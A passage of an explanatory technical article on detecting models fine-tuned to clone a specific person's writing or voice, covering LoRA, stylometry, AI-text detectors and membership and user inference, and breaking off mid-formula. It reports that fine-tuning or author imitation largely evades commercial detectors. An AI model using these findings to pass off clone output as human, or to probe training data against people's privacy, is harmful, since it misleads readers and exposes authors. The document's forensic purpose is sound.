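# Detecting fine-tuned models built to clone a specific person's skill or style

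## What a clone of a person is and what has to be shown

A person clone is a generative AI model that has been trained further on the work of one identifiable person until its output imitates that person. The developer starts with a base model, a general model trained on very large collections of human work to produce text, speech, pictures or program code. The further training, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most known clones imitate writers, illustrators or speakers, but a clone can also be trained on a chess player's games or a programmer's code.

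Detecting a clone means working out whether a particular model was fine-tuned to copy a specific person's skill or style. The work draws on stylometry (measuring habits of expression to compare or identify authors), research into what outsiders can infer about a model's training data, forensic voice comparison, and the law of copyright and publicity. Detection is harder than it looks because output that resembles a person can arise in several other ways, some of which involve no training on that person's work.

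### How fine-tuning on one person works

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes the whole procedure for thirty living authors. The researchers bought each author's complete works as e-books, converted them to plain text and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. OpenAI's model GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt. Each training prompt gave that description and asked for a passage in the style and voice of the named author, and the author's real excerpt served as the answer. The researchers ran the training through OpenAI's commercial interface and never held the model file. Training plus 100,000 words of output cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81, and trained readers preferred the results to imitations by hired writers.

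The training itself works on probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For prompts $x$ and the author's excerpts $y$, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the log-probability of each token the author actually wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

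In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, now used by many developers, that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, together called an adapter, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. A rank-8 adapter for a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix holds 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Developers can share a LoRA adapter as a small separate file, and users can swap one for another on the same base model. A developer can also add $BA$ into $W_0$ and release a single model with no visible adapter.

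Training therefore changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as shifting these predictions towards patterns characteristic of the author. The model picks up subject matter along with style, because the two occur together in an author's writing. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) warns that, for this reason, plain fine-tuning on one author's corpus risks memorising whole passages.

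LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model in different ways. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews a comparison in which LoRA shifted the token probabilities less than full fine-tuning, which fit the new data more closely. Biderman and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), found that capturing 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's weight change takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. In one experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the token input and output layers identical to the base model's. That experiment used reinforcement learning (training by reward) rather than training on one person's texts, so the ratio may be different for a clone.

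Image models follow the same pattern. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) describes how someone fine-tuned a model on a small set of pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, using a public technique called DreamBooth. DreamBooth ties the new style or subject to a rare string such as "sks", so that the model reproduces it when a prompt contains that string.

### Other ways to get the same output

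A hypothetical novelist has published eight novels of about 80,000 words each, 640,000 words in all, and keeps an unfinished ninth on her own computer. A commercial writing service offers its subscribers a choice of "literary voices", and one of them, sold under an invented name, produces pages that her regular readers take for hers. The company says it uses a general model with careful instructions. If her novels were split up the way Chakrabarty and colleagues split up their e-books, they would yield between 1,000 and 2,600 training pairs. A clone would therefore have been cheap to make, but that doesn't show that anyone made one.

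The company's account amounts to in-context imitation, in which someone gives a model samples or instructions at the time of use, without training it. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models three product reviews by one reviewer and asked for a review of something else in the same style. An attempt succeeded if a measure of stylistic distance placed it as close to the samples as two reviews by one person usually are. Five of the models succeeded 0 to 3% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about a third of the time, largely by copying. Roughly 700 of its sentences per prompt type matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 matches among the reviewers' own texts. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of more than 400 everyday authors, also found that models given a few samples struggle to imitate a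 person's implicit style.

So a close, sustained imitation that doesn't copy the person's text is some evidence against plain prompting. That evidence is limited, because the models in Gupta and Ishihara's test date from about January 2026 and the reviewers were unknown people. The result may not apply to a published novelist, since the base model may already have been trained on her books.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into full text, using only Haruki Murakami's novels. The models then reproduced long verbatim passages from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. GPT-4o had copied no more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, but afterwards single runs exceeded 460 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had much the same effect, while training on machine-written stories had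 little. The models had evidently learned the text in their original training, and fine-tuning on literature brought it out. So if the writing service prints a page of our novelist's third book word for word, the book was very probably in somebody's training data, but not necessarily in the service's fine-tuning set, which might contain only Murakami's novels.

Some methods now fall between prompting and training. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on many authors to predict a LoRA adapter for a new author from three sample texts, without any training on that author's work. Zhang and colleagues use an author's texts to compute the shift that fine-tuning would have caused, then apply it to the token probabilities during generation, leaving the weights unchanged. Neither method produces a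 person clone in the sense used here, though a reader could hardly tell from the output.

A company could also train a model on imitations of our novelist's work. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers from leading creative-writing programmes $75 an excerpt to imitate famous authors for their comparison. A few hundred such pieces in her style, or a large collection of fan fiction, would make a fine-tuning set that targets her without including any sentences she wrote.

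A few seconds of audio may be enough to clone a voice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents an openly released speech model that does this from a three-second sample. The voice company ElevenLabs sells clones made with and without fine-tuning. It tells customers that its "instant" clone needs one or two minutes of audio and no model training, while its "professional" clone needs 30 to 180 minutes of audio and some hours of fine-tuning.

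Finally, the source may be a real person who happens to resemble the target. David Greene, a former host at the American broadcaster NPR, sued Google in January 2026 over the male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-like conversations. Google's spokesperson said the voice came from a professional actor the company had hired and paid (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a complaint fails in law even if its facts are true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The ruling therefore did not decide whose voice it is.

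### Four separate claims

"They cloned me" bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The resemblance claim is that the output is like the person's work. Readers' judgements and stylometry test this directly, but the main risk is that shared subject matter inflates the resemblance. Popp and colleagues built a classifier that matched 53% of genuine scientific abstracts to the right author out of about 200. When a model wrote abstracts from outlines of the same papers, with no information about the author, the classifier still matched 31%. Similarly, anything set in our novelist's usual fishing villages will look more like her work than it should, so a fair comparison has to hold the topic fixed.

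The training claim is that the person's work was in the training data. Evidence can come from copied passages, marks the author planted in the text beforehand, records of where the data came from, and two kinds of statistical test. Membership inference checks whether a given text was in the data, and user inference checks whether any of a person's work was. The claim is ambiguous unless it specifies which data. A widely read novelist's work is probably in the base model's original training set, so finding it there is little evidence about the writing service. The accusation that matters is that her work was in the fine-tuning set. Her unfinished ninth novel is useful here because it is her own writing and, if she has kept it private, no model can have trained on it.

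The aim claim is that someone set out to imitate this person. A company that fine-tunes on 5,000 novels, eight of them hers, has trained on her work without setting out to imitate her. The aim claim can also be true when the training claim is false, as with the commissioned imitations. The best evidence of aim is the make-up of the fine-tuning set, together with advertising copy, internal messages, prompts that contain her name, or a trigger string reserved for her style. A striking resemblance is weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

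The responsibility claim is that a particular party made the clone. The service or a contractor may have trained the model, a customer may have uploaded the novels, or the service may have downloaded an adapter a stranger published. Account logs, invoices and training-job records settle this question, and similarity of style is irrelevant to it.

Greene's lawsuit depends on the difference between a voice that resembles his and a model trained on his voice. In the complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he alleges that Google used copies of his voice to "develop, train, and refine" NotebookLM. Google's reply about the actor could be true even if most listeners would take the voice for Greene's.

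### What the investigator has access to

How far anyone can get with these claims depends on access.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Generating samples, comparing them with the person's work, searching for copied passages | The odds the model gave to wordings it did not produce |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how predictable the person's real texts are to the model, and comparing that with a reference model | The origin of the model file and the identity of whoever trained it |
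| Weights | Running any test at will, looking for an adapter, comparing the file with possible base models | The training files themselves, with their names, dates and sources |
| Internal records | Reading the fine-tuning set, job logs, payments and messages | Whatever the company did not record or keep |

A reference model is a comparable model that was not trained on the person's work. It is needed because some prose, such as a cliché, is predictable to any model, so predicting it is not evidence that a model was trained on that work.

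As a subscriber, our novelist can at first examine only the model's outputs. This is usual with commercial products. ElevenLabs customers, for example, cannot download their voice clones as files. Some companies' interfaces also return token probabilities, and openly published models come with their weights. Getting internal records normally takes cooperation or a court order, but they can show things that no test of the model can. ElevenLabs states that it can trace any audio its models generate to the user responsible.

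Investigators won't always get or need evidence in the order the table lists it. If an adapter is posted on a public website, an investigator has the weights but perhaps no records. In another case, a single invoice for scanning eight novels might make the weights unnecessary.

### Error rates and the likelihood ratio

Statistical tests can flag a model that isn't a clone or miss one that is, and a few standard measures describe how often each mistake happens. Suppose the novelist's expert has a test that scores any model from 0 to 100, where a higher score is stronger evidence that the model is a clone of a given author. The expert tries it on ten models with a known history. Five are clones and score 92, 85, 77, 64 and 31. The other five are not clones and score 70, 45, 38, 22 and 10. The expert decides to flag any model that scores 60 or above.

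The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the test catches, here four clones out of five, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, here one in five, or 20%. Both depend on where the expert sets the threshold. At a threshold of 75, the TPR falls to 60% and the FPR to zero, but that zero is too uncertain to quote, because a test with a true FPR of 45% would still clear all five innocent models about one time in twenty.

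The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random clone scores above a random innocent model. Here the clone scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of a clone and an innocent model, so the AUC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, the style measure that Gupta and Ishihara chose reached an AUC of 0.96 at telling pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. Even a test with a high AUC can have a poor TPR at the very low FPR needed for a serious accusation.

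The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A flag at the threshold of 60 has a probability of 80% if the service runs a clone and 20% if it doesn't, so its ratio is 4. The flag should therefore multiply the odds that the service runs a clone by four, whatever they were before. This does not mean that the service is 80% likely to run a clone. The odds can also be multiplied by the ratios from other evidence if the findings are independent.

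According to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*, a forensic firm's tool gave a confidence of 53% to 60% that the model had used Greene's voice in training. The strength of this evidence depends on how the tool scores similar voices that Google never used. If it gives the same score to most baritone broadcasters whose recordings weren't used, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the score is almost no evidence. If it rarely scores such voices above 20%, the same score could be strong evidence.

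## Comparing the text with the person's own writing

An investigator who has only the suspect pages and the person's published work can still run an authorship comparison. The methods come from forensic linguistics, where experts have used them in cases such as those of murderers who sent messages from a victim's phone. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) gives the two assumptions behind them: each person has a distinctive idiolect, or individual way of using the language, and its features recur steadily enough across that person's texts to allow comparison. Both assumptions still hold when a clone may have written the text, but a matching idiolect is then weaker evidence that the person wrote it, and there is no ready-made way to infer from the match that a model was trained on the person's work.

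### Setting up the comparison

The novelist's expert starts by collecting writing that the novelist undisputedly wrote and that is of the same kind as the suspect pages. Chapters from her novels are suitable, but her emails and interviews aren't, because people write differently in different genres. The translator also matters for translated authors, so Chakrabarty and colleagues used only one translator's work for each of Han Kang, Yoko Ogawa, Annie Ernaux and Haruki Murakami.

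The next step is to choose a pool of comparable authors, and a poor choice makes the later results unreliable. Against a pool of thriller writers, any quiet literary prose will look like the novelist's. The pool should hold people of her generation and genre, especially those reviewers compare her with. The ranking-based impostors method, one of six tested in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026), applies the same principle by favouring the other authors' texts that are most similar to the known writing. It repeats the comparison with random subsets of features and texts, and scores the suspect text by how highly the known author ranks.

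Subject matter needs the same care, and one remedy is to mask it. POSNoise replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels and keeps the function words and punctuation, so that "The old boats came in before dark, but nobody had waited" becomes something like "The ADJ NOUN VERB in before NOUN, but nobody had VERB". With a live service, the expert can also fix the subject in advance. The expert writes neutral descriptions of scenes from the unpublished ninth novel, asks the service to write those scenes, and compares the results with the novelist's own pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly held back the excerpts that their models would later have to match.

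The expert then chooses a measure of distance, applies it to pairs of texts with known human authors, and sets the threshold that best separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs. The expert scores the suspect text last, because someone who has already seen its score can always choose a threshold that makes it a match. Even a careful set-up makes mistakes, including when all the texts are human. The verification models in *Catch Me If You Can?* reached 88% to 91% accuracy, or about one error in ten, on human emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts averaging 300 to 600 words.

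### Counting common words

The classic measures count very common words, such as "the", "but" and "of". Writers barely notice how often they use them, and the rates depend less on the topic than the rates of nouns do. The literary scholar John Burrows proposed the best-known measure, Burrows's Delta, in 2002. It starts from the $n$ most frequent words in the whole collection. For word $i$ in text $T$, with rate $f_i(T)$, the expert computes

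$$z_i(T)=\frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that word's rate across the comparison texts. Delta is the average gap between the suspect text $S$ and the known writing $K$:

$$\Delta(S,K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(S)-z_i(K)\right|.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ keeps "the" from outweighing rarer words. Suppose, with invented figures and only three words, that the novelist's scores are +2.0 for "the", −1.5 for "but" and −1.5 for "upon", while the suspect pages score +1.0, −1.0 and +0.5. The gaps are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, so Delta, their mean, is about 1.17. This figure has to be compared with the distances from the suspect pages to other novelists. The match is weak if the next closest novelist is at 1.25, and good if all the others are beyond 2.

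Many variants exist. Mikros (2025), in *Beyond the surface*, used the 1,000 most frequent words and a different distance measure to compare 45 GPT-4o imitations of Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley with the originals. A list that long includes many ordinary words as well as function words, so the topic can affect the result. Mikros held the themes constant to limit this. LambdaG, another of the methods Zeng and Nini tested, uses the order of function words as well as their rates. It builds a small statistical model of the person's masked text and measures how much better that model predicts the suspect text than models of other people do.

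These counts are useful in a dispute because the expert can print the words and show the court where the resemblance lies. They work less well on long fiction. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* that voice and rhythm are spread too thinly through a long story for word counts to capture them reliably.

### Style embeddings and a worked threshold

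A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network on many texts by many people, so that texts by the same person get similar lists and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. LUAR, a widely used network of this type, learned from Reddit posts. The usual distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine distance,

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

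which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

Gupta and Ishihara calibrated this distance on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. No reviewer had written twice about the same product category, so a match could not simply reflect a shared topic. They drew one pair of reviews from each of 2,144 reviewers, plus an equal number of pairs by different people, and repeated this ten times. With the best version of LUAR, same-author pairs were 0.197 apart on average and different-author pairs were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated them was 0.265. A suspect review at 0.22 from the known reviews would count as the same author's, but one at 0.30 would not, even though it is closer than the average different-author pair.

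However, the two sets of distances overlap. If both followed bell curves of equal width, the effect size that Gupta and Ishihara report would imply a standard deviation of about 0.07, and roughly 7% of pairs by different people would fall under the threshold. Those people were random strangers, and the rate would presumably be higher for two novelists who had read each other's work for twenty years.

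The novelist's expert also cannot reuse the threshold of 0.265. Gupta and Ishihara compared six embedding networks on the same reviews and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, so an expert has to set a new threshold for each network and each genre.

The calibration compares the hypothesis that one person wrote both texts with the hypothesis that two people did, and neither is true when a writing service's model produced one of them. A distance of 0.22 places the service's pages within the novelist's normal range. To use that as evidence about the model, an examiner would need to know the distances that clones typically reach and the distances that models reach without training on her writing.

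### How well prompted models do

Gupta and Ishihara had six prompted models imitate the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, and measured how far the imitations were from the reviewers' own writing. Each model wrote 400 reviews. Claude Opus 4.5's were on average 0.377 from the target's, about as far as a random stranger's. DeepSeek 3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of GPT-5.2 were all beyond 0.43, so their imitations were less like the target's writing than another shopper's reviews would have been.

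Gemini 3 Pro came closest, at a distance of 0.300, and was the only model that often passed the threshold. An overlap check showed that it did so by copying the samples. In one case, it kept a reviewer's complaint about not having thought of a brand sooner but replaced the name of the appliance with "the off-brand torture device". On a scale of phrase overlap from 0 to 1, Gemini's output scored above 0.9 against the samples, while reviewers scored 0.33 against their own other work. Telling the model not to copy made almost no difference. Judged by embedding distance alone, its output would have passed as a good imitation, so an expert should check overlap whenever they measure distance. Too little overlap is also informative, because people reuse their favourite phrases and most of the other models did so less than the reviewers themselves.

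Zeng and Nini reached a similar result with a different method. They had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of specific people, using prompts that ranged from one sentence to a staged procedure in which the model drafted several versions and voted on them. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Some methods even rejected the imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations than for human writing.

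Their explanation is that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied, since real people repeat themselves more. The neural methods may therefore have been detecting the general qualities of machine prose as much as the absence of the person's habits. A test that relies partly on those qualities will work less well on clones once training has removed them.

Prompting can do better than these results suggest. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with openly available models succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. Zeng and Nini's study and *Catch Me If You Can?* both deliberately left out fine-tuning.

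### The reversal after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning in one experiment. They chose 50 award-winning authors and gave the same brief to three prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 28 hired writers. The brief contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of a real passage, and it set a limit of 450 words. This produced 150 excerpts by people and 150 by models.

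The fine-tuning half covered 30 of the authors and used only GPT-4o, the one model of the three that customers could fine-tune at the time. Each author's model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human-written ones.

The 28 writers, as expert readers, and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which came from a machine. The writers never judged their own work. Readers saw the author's original passage when choosing which excerpt better captured its voice, but saw only the pair when judging quality.

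| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio (share choosing the machine) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio (share choosing the machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the machine. The ratio divides the odds of picking the machine's excerpt by the odds of picking the human's, so it looks more dramatic than the underlying choices. The shares for the prompted models are calculated from the ratios. The reversal among experts is still large. They chose the machine's excerpt less than a third of the time when the model was prompted and about three-quarters of the time when it was fine-tuned. On style, the fine-tuned model won more than half its comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors,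 and its results were no different for authors with more training text than for those with less. The researchers checked for verbatim passages and found low overlap with the originals, so copying does not explain the result.

Readers in the experiment compared the machine's writing with that of hired imitators and never had to tell it from the author's own, so beating an imitator 74% of the time doesn't show that a clone could pass for the author. The two halves of the experiment also used different authors and models, so the change from 0.16 to 8.16 doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. All three models are also old by now.

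The direction of the change is still hard to dismiss, and it is unsurprising given how fine-tuning works. Prompting leaves in place the habits of phrasing a chat model learned in general training, while fine-tuning can replace them. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some evidence of this in the density of clichés. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 16% of the link between a high AI-detector score and experts' dislike of an excerpt. Afterwards they accounted for about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

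When a company cites studies in which models fail to imitate people, a reader should first check whether those models were prompted rather than fine-tuned. The failure rate of a prompted GPT-4o on emails is not evidence that a model trained on eight novels would fail.

### AI-text detectors

Detectors instead estimate whether a machine wrote the text at all. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, a competing detector, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. The test included only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so Pangram's 3% is a single excerpt, and the true rate could be several times higher, though still far below 97%.

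Just asking a model to imitate a named author seems to weaken detectors too. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI text from a basic prompt and AI text imitating a particular author. The Decoder reports that all three caught the text from the basic prompt almost every time but missed the imitations far more often. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to what they call a feature-inversion trap, in which some features that generally distinguish machine text from human text point the other way when the machine text imitates a person.

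Detectors have become very good at telling machine-written text from human writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on some 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, working from a plain prompt, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. A flag on a novel is therefore strong evidence of AI use, even if the supposed author denies it. Text from a clone may well go unflagged, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a person wrote the novel.

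In the novelist's case, nobody disputes that a machine wrote the pages, but a detector labelling them human can help test the company's claim that it only prompts a general model. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, Pangram labelled 97% of the fine-tuned excerpts human and only 3% of the prompted ones, a likelihood ratio of about 32 in favour of fine-tuning. The small sample makes the real ratio uncertain, and human editing or a better prompt could also lead the detector to label the text human, so the expert would have to repeat the measurement with current models and the current detector. Even if the ratio held up, it would be evidence of fine-tuning but would not show whose prose was used.

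### Authorship tests on fine-tuned clones

Few studies have run authorship tests on the output of models trained to imitate one person. Wang and colleagues provide the most direct figures. They had six classifiers choose which of 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, had written each generated passage. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The classifiers picked the intended author 24% of the time for prompted GPT-4, 53% for a conventionally fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 57% for the researchers' own version, which suppresses subject matter during training.

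In separate tests on real passages by the same authors, those classifiers were right 43% to 82% of the time, averaging about 62%. The clones thus scored within ten points of the authors themselves. This is much better than any result in the studies of prompting, but GPT-4 and Llama are different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Part of the conventional clone's success came from copying. It scored 40 out of 100 for overlap with the author's training text, compared with 27 for the version that suppressed subject matter and 4 for prompted GPT-4. When the researchers also specified the passage's subject, the conventional clone's match rate fell to 44%, while the other version stayed at 55%. An expert who tests the writing service only on the novelist's favourite subjects would miss this difference.

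A forced choice among 30 authors also differs from verification, because the classifier has to pick someone. If the novelist isn't on the list, the classifier will attribute her clone's pages to the listed author whose writing is most similar. If she is on the list but the novelist the service copied isn't, it may attribute the pages to her.

A developer can train a model to score well on an authorship test. Liu, Bahja and colleagues built a network to judge whether two texts share an author, then used its score as the reward while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to write like Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. The resulting stories averaged 0.893 on the network's scale of 0 to 1. Because the model was trained to raise this score, it may overstate the resemblance on any other measure. An expert should therefore use at least one measure that the developer is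 unlikely to have trained on. Burrows's Delta, though old, is a reasonable candidate.

The quickest test is now to paste a page into a leading model and ask who wrote it. Desai and colleagues did this with human writing and gave the models no candidate list, samples or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. Success depended on how familiar the model was with the writer. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. If a model attributes the service's pages to the novelist, that is a good reason to investigate but poor evidence for a court, because those error rates come from human writing and no one has measured how often the model attributes her imitators' pages to her.

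### Comparing texts by prediction

A language model can also be used to compare a text with a person's writing. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on each of eight classic authors, including Austen, Dickens, Twain and Melville, using 643,041 tokens per author. They held back one book by each author and measured every model's cross-entropy loss on it, which is the average of $-\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ over the book's tokens $x_t$. A lower loss means better prediction. Over ten repetitions with different held-back books and training samples, each model always predicted its own author's held-back book better than any other author's. Assigning each book to the model with the lowest loss gave the right author every time.

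To find the source of the signal, the researchers then masked parts of the text and retrained the models. The models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors from content words alone, five from function words alone, and three from parts of speech alone. Content words and function words therefore both contribute, and some of what looks like style here is probably subject matter. The fifteenth Oz book provides evidence against a purely topical explanation. It appeared under L. Frank Baum's name, but scholars now credit it to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The models trained on Thompson's Oz books predicted it better than those trained on Baum's, although all these books share a setting and many characters.

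For the novelist, the expert could train one small model on her books and others on comparable authors, then see which best predicts the service's pages. This requires only the pages from the service. The expert could also reverse the procedure and measure how well the service's own model predicts her books, but this requires the model's token probabilities and tests whether it was trained on her books, not whether it imitates her style. Stropkay and colleagues' perfect score would not apply to the reversed test, because each of their models was trained on only one author, whereas a commercial base model may have been trained on all eight of her novels before anyone fine-tuned it.

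### What a match can support

If every measure places the service's pages well inside the novelist's normal range, this establishes that they resemble her writing better than her readers' impressions could. But it doesn't show that the model was trained on her work, because the scores don't depend on how the model came to write that way.

The expert can narrow the gap by building a model for each rival explanation and scoring its output too. The expert fine-tunes one model on the novelist's eight novels, which at the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues paid would probably cost less than a few hours of the expert's time. A second model is fine-tuned on novels by the writers most like her. To give the company's account a fair chance, the expert also gives a current general model the most careful instructions they can write. Each model then writes the same scenes from the ninth novel several hundred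 times, and the expert compares the distances between these versions and her real pages with the service's distance. If the clone often comes as close as the service does and the prompted model hardly ever does, the likelihood ratio favors cloning over the company's account.

The ratio would still compare only those particular explanations. A model fine-tuned on hired imitations of the novelist could score just as well as one fine-tuned on her books. Refining the style measure won't reliably separate the two models, because their training sets share a style and differ in who wrote the sentences.

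## Testing whether a language model was trained on the person's writing

Training on a sentence makes a model better at predicting it, and membership inference tests for this improvement. The expert gives the service's model a page from one of the novelist's books and records the probability the model assigns to each word. Most versions of the test therefore need token probabilities, which the writing service may not give its subscribers.

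### The loss test and the reference model

The simplest test flags a text as training data if the model's cross-entropy loss on it is below a threshold. This test can be wrong because some texts are easy for any model to predict. For example, a page of plain dialogue might have a loss of 2.1 under a model that never trained on it, while a page of dense description might have a loss of 3.4 under a model that did.

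Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 10,000 short excerpts from the news collection XSum, then tried to tell these from 10,000 other XSum excerpts. The loss test had an AUC of 0.74 but caught only 5.5% of the training excerpts at a false positive rate of 1%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that such tests should be judged by their true positive rate at very low false positive rates, 0.1% or less, because a test can have good average accuracy without confidently identifying any training text.

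A reference model corrects for difficulty. The expert measures the loss $L$ of the same text under both models and subtracts:

$$\text{gain}(x)=L_{\text{ref}}(x)-L_{\text{suspect}}(x).$$

If the reference model's losses on the two pages above are 2.1 and 3.6, the dialogue has a gain of zero and the description a gain of 0.2, so ranking by gain puts them in the right order. Using the original GPT-2 as the reference raised the AUC on the news excerpts to 0.96 and the TPR at 1% FPR to 14.7%.

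The best reference is normally the base model itself. If the base model learned the novelist's books during its original training, the suspect model inherited that knowledge, and subtraction largely cancels it. This leaves the effect of fine-tuning, which is what the accusation is about. But the expert must identify the right base model. In one of Ilić and colleagues' checks, using a smaller relative of the base model as the reference lowered their test's AUC from 0.895 to 0.789.

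To test whether a model was trained on a particular text, Carlini and colleagues compared it with many other models, some trained with the text and some without it. Their method can require training hundreds of extra models, which is impractical for a large base model but conceivable for a clone, because fine-tuning costs much less.

### Testing for a person rather than a passage

User inference does not require the expert to have the actual training texts. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) begin by asking whether a model belongs to the family of models trained on a person's data. Answering this directly would require training many models, so they instead test whether fresh samples of the person's writing look more like draws from the suspect model or from the reference model.

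For a choice between two fully specified distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, gives the best possible test, which is the ratio of the probabilities. If the samples $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$ are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum. Dividing by $m$ makes people with different numbers of samples comparable:

$$\hat T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}.$$

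Suppose three equally long passages by the novelist have log-probabilities of −2,040, −1,985 and −2,110 under the service's model and −2,100, −2,030 and −2,125 under the base model. The differences are 60, 45 and 15, so their mean, $\hat T$, is 40. Fine-tuning has made her prose more predictable to the model, but fine-tuning on almost any literary fiction would do that to some degree.

Kandpal and colleagues tried the statistic on GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on half the people in each of three collections and held out a tenth of everyone's texts for the test. The AUC was 0.88 for emails from the energy company Enron, 0.66 for news articles (treating each website as a person) and 0.56 for Reddit comments. These are old results on a tiny model, and even the Enron AUC makes the test look better than it is when few false positives are allowed. At an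 FPR of 1%, the test identified 4.4% of the Enron senders whose emails were in the training set, or about three of the 68.

Their analysis explains why the collections differ. Let $\alpha$ be the person's share of the fine-tuning data, $D_u$ the distribution of their writing and $D_{-u}$ that of everyone else's. If both models reproduced their training distributions perfectly, the long-run average $\bar T$ of the statistic would satisfy

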